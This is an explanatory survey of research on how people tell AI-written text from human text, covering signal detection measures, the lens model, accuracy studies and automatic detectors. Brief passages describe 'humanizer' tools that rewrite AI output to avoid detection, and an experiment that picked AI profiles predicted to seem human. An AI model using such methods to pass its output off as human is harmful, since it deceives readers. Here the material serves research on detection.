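# How People Tell AI Text from Human Text: The Cues They Use and How Reliable Their Judgment Is

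## What judges are asked to do and how their cues are measured

In human detection of AI-generated text, a reader tries to tell, without software, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Teachers do this with essays, admissions committees with personal statements, and shoppers with reviews. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce more of it; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers study human detection by collecting texts whose origin they know, showing them to people, called judges, and recording their verdicts. A cue is anything in the text that a judge could base a verdict on, such as a spelling mistake or an anecdote about a grandmother.

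The experiment descends from a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. An interrogator trades typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman, and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. The figures of five minutes and 70% that people sometimes quote as a pass mark come from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) explains.

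### The task formats

In the simplest design, the judge reads one text and answers "human" or "AI". A teacher reading an essay is in roughly the same position and can compare it only with a general idea of how students and chatbots write. The judge also has to decide how much suspicion is enough to answer "AI", and people set that threshold differently.

Putting a human text and an AI text side by side removes that decision, because the judge knows that exactly one of them came from a machine. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 3,824 people a short story about something like deception or irony, a question about it, and two correct answers, one from a person and one from OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half the judges had to pick the human answer and half the AI answer. These tasks are logically the same, since identifying one answer also identifies the other.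 Yet people did better when asked to find the AI answer, so even the wording of the question can affect how well they judge. The difference was large with GPT-5's answers.

In a live conversation, the judge can ask questions to find cues. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which a judge typed to a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge said which was the person, how confident they were, and why. Other games give the judge only one partner. *Who are you?* describes one in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a human or a bot. Jones and Bergen expect the two-partner version to be harder for the machine to pass, because the judge can compare it with a real person and knows how many of the partners are machines. No two live conversations are alike,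 so researchers who use this format cannot show the same text to many judges.

In another design, judges look for the point where a text switches from human to machine writing. In the game Real or Fake Text?, which Liam Dugan and colleagues described in 2023, a passage opens with human sentences and a language model may take over partway through. The player reads one sentence at a time and stops at the first that seems machine-made. Picking the exact sentence where the model takes over earns the most points, picking a later one earns fewer, and picking an earlier one earns none. Someone who guesses among ten sentences will rarely pick the right one, so a hit rate far below the 50% expected from guessing in a two-way choice can still be well above chance.

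What judges know beforehand also matters. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, on material ranging from restaurant reviews to radiology reports. In one of them, a chat study, people who knew that their partner might be an AI were 85% accurate, compared with 52% for people who did not. The study had only 21 participants, too few to estimate the size of that gap reliably, though its direction is unsurprising.

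### Why accuracy alone misleads

Most of the studies in that review report a single figure, the share of all judges' verdicts that were correct. A figure of 57% could come from a group in which everyone does slightly better than chance, or from a few good judges among many who guess. The share of correct verdicts can also mislead about an individual judge, as two hypothetical judges show.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 AI texts and 100 human texts. Ana labels 60 of the AI texts and 40 of the human texts as AI. Ben labels 90 of the AI texts and 75 of the human texts as AI. The share of AI texts that a judge correctly labels as AI is the true positive rate, which is 0.60 for Ana and 0.90 for Ben. The share of human texts that a judge wrongly labels as AI is the false positive rate, which is 0.40 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben. Ana is right about 120 of the 200 texts (60%) and Ben about 115 (57.5%),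 so Ana is more accurate.

But that ranking depends on the share of texts that came from an AI, even if each judge's ability stays the same. If nine texts in ten came from an AI, Ana would still score 60% and Ben would score 83.5%. If only one in ten did, Ben would drop to 31.5%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for studies of perception, pulls the two things apart. Suppose each text leaves the judge with some amount of suspicion. AI texts leave more of it on average, but the amounts vary, so that the suspicion from AI texts and from human texts forms two overlapping bell curves. The judge answers "AI" whenever the suspicion passes some threshold. How far apart the curves lie is the judge's sensitivity, d′. Where the threshold sits, relative to the midpoint between the curves, is the response bias, c. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection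 theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −[z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. For Ana the two z values are 0.25 and −0.25, so d′ is about 0.51 and c is 0. For Ben they are 1.28 and 0.67, so d′ is about 0.61 and c about −0.98. A negative c means a leaning towards "AI" and a positive one a leaning towards "human". Ben, then, separates the two kinds of text at least as well as Ana does, and loses on accuracy because of a very low threshold. With the threshold at the midpoint, Ben would be right about 62% of the time. (The gap in d′ itself is nothing to build on. With 100 texts of each kind, luck could easily produce it.)

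The same theory predicts a judge's accuracy on side-by-side pairs from their d′ on single texts. The predicted proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position back into a proportion. This gives 64% for Ana and 67% for Ben.

In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024), the same people judged single texts and then pairs of social media comments. They were right on 57% of the single texts and 78% of the pairs. Their average d′ on the single texts was 0.40, from which the formula for converting d′ to accuracy on pairs predicts only about 61%, so most of the improvement presumably came from the change in material rather than from side-by-side comparison. On the single texts, the judges also leaned towards answering "human", recognising 61% of the human texts and 53% of the AI ones.

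Some cautions about d′:

- It is free of bias only if the two bell curves have the same spread. If they do not, comparing judges with thresholds as different as Ana's and Ben's is risky.
- A judge who catches every AI text has a true positive rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common repair adds 0.5 to the number of "AI" verdicts and 1 to the number of texts before dividing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of human and AI teammates, used this repair. It also left "Not sure" answers out of the calculation, so its d′ covers only the cases in which people committed themselves.
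- In side-by-side studies the symbols shift their meaning. Zhao and colleagues applied the plain formulas to answers of "first" or "second". Their c therefore measures a leaning towards one position on the page, and their d′ runs √2 times larger than it would for single texts.

d′ can also be negative. A small negative value may be due to chance or to a judge mixing up the response buttons, but a large one needs another explanation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains why bias can't be the cause. A bias towards answering "human" shifts the judge's threshold equally for all texts, so it can't make human texts seem more machine-like than AI texts. The judge must be treating some signs of AI writing as signs of human writing, or the reverse.

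### The lens model

Researchers use a model from the psychologist Egon Brunswik to describe how judges interpret evidence. People often have to judge something they cannot observe, such as a stranger's intelligence or tomorrow's rain, from cues they can observe. In the model, these cues act as a lens between the fact and the judgment.

In authorship judgments, the fact to be judged is who wrote the text. A cue's validity is how strongly it is associated with the true source, and its use is how strongly it shifts the judge's verdicts, whether or not the judge knows it. For example, a judge might ignore typos even though they are a valid sign of a human author, or rely heavily on first-person stories even though they appear equally often in the human and AI texts being judged. Accuracy depends on how well the judge's use of cues matches their validity.

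The numbers come from two regressions on the same list of cues, one predicting the true source and one predicting the verdicts. The lens model equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, trace to a 1964 paper by Ledyard Tucker, ties them together:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the verdicts and the true sources.
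- R_e, predictability, is how well the cues together predict the true source.
- R_s, consistency, is how well the same cues predict the judge's verdicts. It is low for someone who weighs the same cue differently from one text to the next.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the judge weighs the cues just as their validity warrants, and negative if the judge has them backwards.
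- C is the correlation between the two regressions' errors. It rises above zero when the judge picks up something valid that is missing from the researcher's list, or combines cues in a way that a weighted sum misses. (It has nothing to do with the bias c.)

The equation is useful because it separates different causes of the same score. If half the texts are AI-written and a judge answers "AI" half the time, accuracy of 60% means r_a = 0.20. With C at zero, that score could come from R_e = 0.80, R_s = 0.70 and G = 0.36, where the cues distinguish the sources well but the judge misreads them. It could also come from R_e = 0.25, R_s = 0.80 and G = 1, where the judge reads the cues perfectly but they hardly distinguish the sources. Teaching might help the first judge, but there is almost nothing to teach the second.

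Karelaia and Hogarth averaged results over 259 judgment tasks from studies published between 1954 and 2006. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks.) Mean achievement was 0.55 and mean matching was 0.81. Matching was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. This suggests that matching may be lower when people judge authorship, since a paragraph of prose offers dozens of cues.

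In the authorship studies, the texts often contain cues that distinguish AI from human writing. Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features, such as length, typos, punctuation and redundancy. A simple statistical model given those features identified the human answer in about 98% of pairs with GPT-4 and 93% of pairs with GPT-5, well above the human judges' accuracy. Judges can also use cues backwards, or at least language models can. When Laubrock had language models judge German chat messages, several had a G between −0.49 and −0.61. They treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the human messages in that collection had more of both.

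### Finding out which cues people use

The obvious way to find out which cues judges use is to ask them. This is easy to do, and it turns up cues that no researcher would have listed. Zhao and colleagues, for example, built their 12 features from what judges wrote.

Regressing judges' verdicts on measured features of the texts avoids relying on the judges' own explanations, but correlated features are hard to separate. Longer answers tend to contain more detail and more punctuation, so a weight on length may reflect the effect of one of those instead. The regression also gives no weight to features that nobody measured. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, used judges' stated reasons only to suggest features for such a regression, then tested its results by showing new judges texts selected to look human.

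The clearest evidence that a cue affects judgments comes from experiments that change one feature of a text. For example, a researcher adds three typos to a text and randomly assigns judges to see either the original or the altered copy. If the altered copy gets fewer "AI" verdicts, the typos caused the drop. Each cue needs its own experiment, and changing only one feature is hard. Adding a family anecdote, for instance, also makes a text longer and more informal. These experiments show only which cues judges use. Finding out whether typos actually indicate human writing requires comparing texts whose authors are known.

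When these methods disagree, there is reason to trust judges' own explanations least. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes experiments in which people gave reasons for their behaviour that were demonstrably not the cause. In one, passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%, yet nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly cannot observe how they reach a judgment. Instead, they answer from a theory of what would plausibly sway a person, which is sometimes correct.

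Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that people plainly do have access to their own reasoning sometimes, so the useful question is when. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that people report well on what they were attending to at the time, and badly when later asked to explain themselves. On that view, a judge who stopped at a typo and thought "no chatbot would do that" can say so, but one who found the whole text a bit too smooth may not know what made it seem that way. Some judges in Jones and Bergen's games wrote that they "can just tell".

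Zhao and colleagues tested self-reports by comparing the features people named with the features that predicted their choices. With GPT-4's answers, the two agreed fairly well in both direction and emphasis (about 0.63 on an index where 1 is full agreement). With GPT-5's answers, the features named by people looking for the AI answer matched the features that predicted their choices no better than a shuffled list would have.

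Even the good result is weaker than it looks. Each person judged only one pair, so the match is between the crowd's average explanation and its average behaviour, and individuals could be wrong about themselves in ways that cancel out. A shared, roughly correct theory of how chatbots write would also produce this match. Ruling that out would require a control that Nisbett and Wilson used, in which people who never made the judgment guess which features would sway someone who did.

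## How often judges are right and what that depends on

The text studies in Ramos's review report accuracies from 28% to 100%, many of them in the fifties. Ramos concludes that people in general can't reliably tell AI content from human content. Of the 24 estimates for text, only two have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%. One comes from Szabó and colleagues (2026), whose 576 Hungarian readers were right about the author of a narrative text 66% of the time. The other comes from the participants in the 21-participant chat study who knew that their partner might be an AI.

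The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, mostly because of how those intervals work.

### What "not above chance" means

A confidence interval is the range of true accuracies that fit the data reasonably well, and it narrows as the data grow. Most of the studies published only a pooled percentage, so Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, as if each person had given a single verdict. With n raters, an interval of this kind (a Wilson interval) clears 50% only if the observed accuracy is above 0.5 + 0.98/√n. For small studies that is a very high bar:

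| Judges | Reported accuracy | Needed to count as above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 raters of physical therapy applications | 97% and 99% | impossible |
| 5 medical readers of spine scan reports | 78% | 94% |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | 56% | 74% |
| 20 reviewers of surgery manuscripts | 54% | 72% |
| 151 readers of restaurant reviews | 53% | 58% |
| 576 readers of Hungarian narratives | 66% | 54% |

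The two physical therapy raters could not have passed even with a perfect score. But they judged 97% of a set of personal statements correctly, which is too many to be luck, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. A very wide interval is still fair when estimating whether other people could do the same. It is also fair for two expert poets who each picked out an AI poem, since both could have guessed correctly by luck.

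Using the number of judges as the sample size is exact only if each judge gives one verdict, or is always right or always wrong. Otherwise, it understates the precision of the results. Treating every verdict as independent would overstate it, because verdicts by the same judge or about the same text tend to be right or wrong together. A proper analysis would model both judges and texts, but that requires data on individual verdicts, which most of the studies didn't publish.

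A study can also fail to show that people beat chance even when they do. Suppose the true accuracy is 58%. A study with 20 judges would have to observe 72% accuracy to count as above chance, so it would nearly always miss the effect. Ramos got an average of 58% across the seven studies of application statements and academic writing, weighted by their number of raters. Those studies had 178 raters in total, which puts the average right at the edge of counting as above chance, even by Ramos's own standard.

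In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found no significant difference between people's ratings of news fragments written by humans and those written by six language models, and concluded that people cannot tell them apart. But about 98% of the fragments came from the models. If the 2,318 judgments followed that share, fewer than 50 concerned human writing. A comparison this unbalanced can't rule out a d′ of about 0.33, or roughly 57% accuracy.

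An older experiment gives much stronger evidence of chance performance. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 people read five passages each from stories, local news or recipes, cut off soon after 100 words. Those who judged human texts against the output of OpenAI's GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, while those who judged them against its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time. The GPT-3 group had 390 people, so even a confidence interval based on the number of people rather than the number of judgments extends only about five points either side, and a true accuracy well above 55% is unlikely.

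The lowest figure in the range, 28%, is a true positive rate, the chance that 20 university English instructors recognised a machine translation as one. Someone who can tell human and machine translations apart quite well could still score this low if they strongly favoured answering "human".

Ramos searched only one database, Scopus, and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records. Ramos acknowledges that this may miss work from computer science venues. Two of the largest recent studies come from such venues, and their results differ by almost 30 percentage points.

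### Two large studies, 59% and 88%

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected verdicts from 214 people on 500 texts in 10 genres, half of them by humans and half by language models. After quality checks they analysed 7,943 verdicts, and about 59% were correct. The judges leaned slightly towards "human". Their accuracy is above chance even by Ramos's yardstick, which requires 57% with 214 raters, but it is still weak. Assuming a neutral threshold, 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46, slightly below that of Ana, the more accurate of the two hypothetical judges in the previous section.

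Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, report an average accuracy of 87.6% over nearly 8,800 items from 16 datasets in nine languages. They excluded lay judges because they wanted to know how good people can get. Their 19 annotators were native speakers of the languages they judged, and all worked in natural language processing, the field that builds language models. Six were undergraduates with a year or two of research on detecting AI text, and the rest were master's students, doctoral students and postdocs. Many of the datasets were judged by only one person. The perfect score on Russian news, for example, came from a single doctoral student.

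The annotators also described what gave the AI texts away:

- Human texts had concrete details such as names, exact dates, figures and links, where the models stayed general.
- The models missed regional, cultural and religious nuance, which the annotators noticed in Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese.
- Human texts varied a lot in length, structure and mood. The AI texts tended to follow a formula and stay neutral or upbeat.
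- AI texts had bullet points and other formatting, and sometimes words from the wrong language.

These are impressions, since Wang and colleagues did not measure the features themselves. They also suspect that the human texts may have lost their formatting during collection and conversion. Annotators could then have picked out an AI text by its bullet points alone, so part of the 87.6% accuracy may reflect how the datasets were made.

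### Why the figures differ so much

*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* calls the studies in this field "incomparable in almost every aspect". Any two of them usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much each difference affects accuracy, though some estimates are possible.

**Pairs or single texts.** Most of Wang's items were pairs, which are easier to judge than single texts. If all had been pairs, 87.6% accuracy would correspond to a d′ (a measure of how well judges can tell the two kinds of text apart) of about 1.63. With that d′, a judge who favors neither answer would be right about 79% of the time on single texts, using Φ(d′/2). The use of pairs would then explain about 8 points of the 29-point gap in accuracy between Wang's annotators and Kalashnikova's judges.

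In Wang's study, one annotator was right about 80% of single Russian academic summaries, while accuracy was 100% on pairs of Russian news articles. By the same conversion, pairing alone should have raised 80% to about 88%, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from the material or the annotator.

The annotator also judged Arabic tweets one at a time and got only 50.1% right. The mix of texts matters here too, because two-thirds of the tweets came from AI. In the Gulf dialect, the annotator recognised 81% of the human tweets and 29% of the AI ones, which is 46% correct overall but would be 55% with equal numbers of each. The low score comes from a strong tendency to answer "human". The annotator's d′ is slightly positive, though with so few tweets that could be luck.

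Differences between the judges probably explain much of the remaining 20 points. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Biyang Guo and colleagues in which frequent users of language models averaged above 90% accuracy, while people who had rarely or never used them got 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer found near-perfect accuracy among people who often write with ChatGPT.

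**Language.** Wang's annotators did best in Chinese, English, Arabic, Italian and Russian, but the type of text and the annotators also differed between languages. The English texts, for example, were all summaries of peer reviews, judged by one undergraduate.

Language alone explains little about how accurate judges are, since results vary widely even within Japanese. Wang's two Japanese annotators judged 86.4% of news pairs correctly. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave 403 members of the Japanese public eight comments on government policy, one by a human and seven by different AI systems, and found that they had little ability to tell which was which. In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers of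 390 of these people and found that accuracy stayed near chance whatever strategy they described. However, people answered on a seven-point scale and the undecided midpoint counted as wrong, so random answers would score 43% rather than 50%.

**Genre.** Kalashnikova and colleagues found structured and factual formats easier to judge than more complex genres. But in Wang and colleagues' results, Wikipedia texts were among the hardest to judge, even though they are structured and factual. In Vietnamese, accuracy was 50.7% on pairs of Wikipedia texts and 80.3% on pairs of news articles. Wang and colleagues point out that models imitate Wikipedia well because it is so common in their training data. If so, accuracy depends on how closely a model's usual style matches what people write in that genre, and a ranking of genres from one study may not carry over to another.

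Results vary even within a genre. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists were right about 49.3% of research abstracts in their field. Ear, nose and throat specialists were right about 44.7% in an almost identical study, and judges in an earlier study of biomedical abstracts were right about 68%. The urologists were right more often about human abstracts than AI ones, while the ear, nose and throat specialists did better on the AI ones.

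There is little evidence that people judge longer texts more accurately, even though longer texts offer more cues. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the Arabic tweets partly to their shortness, but the surgery reviewers were only 54% accurate with full manuscripts of about 2,500 words.

The effect of length is clearer for machines. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models had to name the author of a text, which is much harder than answering "human" or "AI". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of stories over 4,000 words, with about 30 stories in each group. Length may help human readers less because they may well have decided by the second paragraph, while a program can count features through the whole text.

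**The model.** Newer and larger models are not always harder to spot. Accuracy did drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and Zaitsu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 misled judges more than the older GPT-4o did, although they used only one text from each model. But in *A moral Turing test*, which paid people for correct answers, accuracy rose from 64% with OpenAI's davinci-002 to 71% with the more advanced davinci-003. One of Wang's annotators judged Italian news by three models and did worst, at 88%, on the smallest, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Italian. The same person was right almost every time with the much larger Llama 3 405B and GPT-4o.

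One possible explanation is that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to recognise. Clark and colleagues gave GPT-3 three human texts and let it continue in the same manner. Someone who just asks a modern chatbot for a news article gets the chatbot's default style, which may be fluent but still easy to recognise.

**The prompt.** Wang's annotators wrote new prompts that asked for specific details, no bullet points, and more variety in length and mood. When they judged the new output for 13 of the datasets, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. Converted as before, that is about 66% on single texts, no better than Szabó's Hungarian readers. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that much of the experts' advantage depended on the model not having been asked to write differently. Other experts might have done worse, since these judges knew what the new prompts said.

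**Warning.** In the chat study by Silvia Kober and colleagues (2026), women talked to a virtual avatar controlled by either an AI or a human experimenter. Participants who were warned beforehand identified which it was with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who weren't. The unwarned participants had no reason to look for cues during the conversation and had to judge from memory afterwards, so a large gap is plausible. In the other experiments described here, the judges knew before they started reading that they would have to tell AI text from human text. People skimming hotel reviews usually aren't trying to do that, so these experiments probably overstate how often people notice AI text in daily life.

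### How automatic detectors compare

The best automatic detectors do far better than ordinary judges. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and 1,992 passages from each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The best detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI passages for any combination of genre and model. Its error rates on restaurant reviews, its weakest genre, work out to a d′ of about 4.5, roughly ten times that of Kalashnikova's judges.

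GPTZero and OriginalityAI, two other commercial detectors, wrongly flagged up to about 2% of the human passages in a genre. GPTZero missed up to 7% of AI passages, and OriginalityAI missed up to 4.5%. The fourth detector, a free one trained on GPT-2's output, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

These results somewhat overstate how well all four detectors perform, because Jabarian and Imas chose each one's threshold on the same passages they used to test it. In *TURING*, two detectors reached 88%, well above the human judges' 59% but well below Pangram's results.

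Zaitsu and colleagues used a fairly simple program to classify 450 Japanese comments as human or AI with 99.8% accuracy. The program counted function words, pairs of word types and phrase patterns. Their human judges read texts from the same collection, so the human and AI texts differed enough to tell apart, but in ways people don't readily notice.

Detectors have some of the same weaknesses as people. Most do worse on short texts, and GPTZero and OriginalityAI also do worse on text that has gone through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI output to avoid detection. When Wang and colleagues ran 26 detection methods on text generated from their annotators' new prompts, 19 became less accurate.

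## The cues judges name and the cues that move their verdicts

Judges may score near chance even when the texts contain valid cues, as the Japanese readers did. To find out what goes wrong in such cases, Jakesch and colleagues compared the cues people name, the cues that influence their verdicts and the cues that distinguish AI text from human text.

### Six experiments with online profiles

The texts were short self-introductions of the kind written by Airbnb hosts, members of the dating site OkCupid, and freelancers on Guru.com. Jakesch and colleagues collected tens of thousands of real profiles from each site and used them to further train a language model, GPT-2 for the Airbnb profiles and GPT-3 for the others. The models therefore imitated each site's style, which made their text harder to spot than text in a chatbot's default style. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged profiles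 from a pool of 7,600.

Half the profiles in the three main experiments came from AI:

| Profiles | Model | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, 30–60 words | GPT-2 | 2,000 | 52.2% |
| OkCupid, 60–90 words | GPT-3 | 1,000 | 51.4%, or 51.6% with a bonus on offer |
| Guru.com, 60–90 words | GPT-3 | 1,000 | 50.3%, or 51.2% with feedback |

The bonus was $3 for getting at least 9 of 12 profiles right. Judges in the feedback group learned after each profile whether they had been correct. Neither the bonus nor the feedback made a significant difference. Judges answered on a five-point scale. With "not sure" counted as suspecting AI, 53.8% of the answers were "human".

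Although their accuracy was near chance, the judges agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Two people who judged the same profile gave the same verdict about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

But the judges agreed far more than their accuracy can explain. They were right 51.7% of the time on average across the three experiments. If they had agreed only because they all detected some trace of the true source, that accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.001. Nearly all of the agreement must have come from features that made a profile seem human or artificial regardless of who wrote it.

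Agreement between judges was low, with a kappa of 0.07. This suggests that people shared a slight tendency to suspect the same profiles, but that most of what decided a single verdict varied from person to person. Jeff Hancock, one of the researchers, goes further than this result supports when he says in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) that everyone was relying on the same flawed rules of thumb.

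### The reasons people gave

Halfway through, each judge explained one verdict in their own words. Jakesch and colleagues sorted 800 of these explanations. About 40% concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone, and a few mentioned form, such as a template-like feel.

The most common reason, at 14%, was specific detail, which people took as a sign of a human author. Another 10% found the profile genuinely personal, 6% mentioned family or life history and 6% mentioned warmth. Signs of AI included nonsense (7%), generic content (6%) and implausible content (4%). One judge doubted a profile because a full-time manager at a nuclear plant wouldn't travel enough to care about hotel amenities.

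Judges cited grammatical errors as a sign of AI in 7% of the explanations and as a sign of a human in 5%, depending on whether they imagined a clumsy program or a careless person. Counting reasons can't show which belief influenced the verdicts more.

### Cue use and cue validity side by side

To measure how cues influenced verdicts, Jakesch and colleagues computed about 180 features of the profiles. Software can't reliably tell whether a profile makes sense, so they also had 1,300 other people mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, with two or three people reading each one. They narrowed the list to 15 features and ran two regressions. The first used the features to predict 38,866 verdicts, which showed how strongly each cue was related to what judges decided (its "use"). The second used them to predict whether a person or an AI wrote each of 4,690 profiles, which showed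 how well each cue indicated the true source (its "validity").

| Feature | Odds ratio for an "AI" verdict (use) | Odds ratio for AI authorship (validity) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical issues | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
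| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99* |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01* |
| Number of words | 0.90 | 1.08* |
| Focus on the past | 0.94 | 1.00* |
| "Authentic" (spontaneous) words | 0.95 | 0.95* |
| Second-person pronouns | 1.06 | 0.97* |
| Swear words | 0.97 | 0.97* |
| Filler words | 1.01* | 1.12 |

*The 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the direction is uncertain.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the number that multiplies those odds when one feature goes up by one step and the others stay the same. Ratios above 1 point towards AI and ratios below 1 towards a human.

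An odds ratio of 1.47 means that the odds are 47% higher. Jakesch and colleagues describe this as 47% more likely, but the probability rises by less. If a profile has a 50% probability of being AI-written, one step more repetition raises the odds from even to 1.47 to 1, which is a probability of 59.5%, about a fifth higher.

A step is probably one standard deviation of the feature, because the constants in both regressions match the overall odds, as they would with standardised features. If so, the ratios for grammar mean that judges were slightly more suspicious of ungrammatical profiles, even though these were much less likely to be AI-written. An otherwise average profile had a 49% chance of an "AI" verdict if all its readers marked it as ungrammatical, compared with 45% if none did. Its chance of actually being AI-written was about 38% in the first case and 53% in the second.

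Judges also took rare word pairs and long words as signs of AI, but people used more of both than the models did. They took contractions as a sign of human writing, though these were more common in the AI profiles. The only cues that judges clearly interpreted correctly were nonsense, repetition and conversational words. In one nonsensical GPT-2 profile, the host claimed to love skiing on Vermont's snow in the summer.

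Judges also treated first-person pronouns and family words as signs of a human author, though neither was significantly associated with the text's actual source. Judges did overrate family words: the confidence interval for their validity ratio, 0.95 to 1.08, excludes the 0.91 that judges acted on. The interval for first-person pronouns is wider, from 0.87 to 1.12, so these pronouns may have been as good a sign of a human author as judges assumed.

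The two columns also give a rough value for matching, the G of the lens model equation. If the features are uncorrelated and b stands for the logarithm of each odds ratio, then

G ≈ Σ(b_use · b_validity) / √(Σb_use² · Σb_validity²)

This comes to about 0.08, far below the average of 0.81 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for other kinds of judgment. The three cues judges used correctly would have made G clearly positive, but the four they used backwards cancel about two-thirds of that contribution. The figure is approximate because the features are actually correlated.

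Individual features show a similar pattern. Of all the features Jakesch and colleagues computed, first-person singular pronouns had the strongest correlation with verdicts (−0.21) but almost none with the source (0.03). The share of rare words had the strongest correlation with the source (−0.22). People used more of them, but judges were slightly more likely to attribute profiles with more rare words to AI (0.07). Human profiles also repeated fewer words, which correlated with the source almost as strongly (−0.20) but hardly at all with verdicts (−0.02).

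### Where the stated reasons fit the verdicts

Some of the reasons people gave for their verdicts match the regression results. People said that family content and first-person speech seemed human, and both made a "human" verdict more likely. In their explanations, people cited errors slightly more often as a sign of AI than as a sign of a human, and errors made an "AI" verdict slightly more likely.

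Other reasons judges gave matched their verdicts less well. About 3% of the explanations correctly named unusual words as a sign of human writing, but judges as a group leaned toward calling text with unusual words AI-written. Warmth came up in 6% of the explanations, but the share of positive emotion words in a text had almost no correlation with verdicts (−0.01).

A mismatch like this doesn't prove that people were wrong about themselves. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people say they want from AI answers and what they reward, draws on older research that compared the weights people report with the weights their judgments show, and found that people had real but partial insight into their own judgments. A poor match can also arise because people judge inconsistently, or because the researcher measured something other than what people meant. For example,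 a profile can be warm without many positive emotion words. Specific detail, the most common reason people gave, has no direct counterpart among the 15 features, and the weight on length may partly reflect it.

The 15 features predicted new verdicts correctly 57.6% of the time, and a small language model trained on the verdicts was right 58.1% of the time. Both were only a few points better than always predicting "human", which would have been right about 54% of the time. But judges agreed so little that even someone who knew what share of people would suspect each profile could have predicted individual verdicts only about 61% of the time. The features therefore seem to capture a good part of what the judges had in common.

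### How much the profiles gave away

Jakesch and colleagues also tested a simple rule that labelled a profile as AI if at least a third of the people who had marked it up found it nonsensical or repetitive, regardless of who they thought wrote it. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for judges who were asked directly who wrote the profiles.

So the profiles did contain useful information that ordinary readers could notice. But the comparison favors the rule, because the rule combines two or three people's observations. A single reader marked 13.6% of the AI profiles and 9.6% of the human ones as nonsensical, and 12.7% and 7.1%, respectively, as repetitive. A rule based on one reader's marks would be roughly 55% accurate.

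Research on personality judgment, which Laubrock cites, distinguishes detecting a cue from using it. The people who marked up the profiles were told to look for nonsense and repetition. The judges may have overlooked these problems, or noticed them and given more weight to something else. Jakesch and colleagues' data can't show which happened.

The fit of the second regression implies that even someone who made the best use of all 15 features would have classified only about 62% of the profiles correctly. Judges lost around ten percentage points of accuracy by misusing cues, and the rest of their errors came from the weakness of the cues themselves. A detector that used more features might have done better.

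### AI profiles chosen to seem human

If judges share beliefs about what human writing looks like, someone can exploit those beliefs without a better language model. In three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues generated new profiles with the same models as before and kept only the fifth they predicted would seem most human to judges. About 200 new people in each experiment judged a mix of these selected profiles, ordinary AI profiles and real ones.

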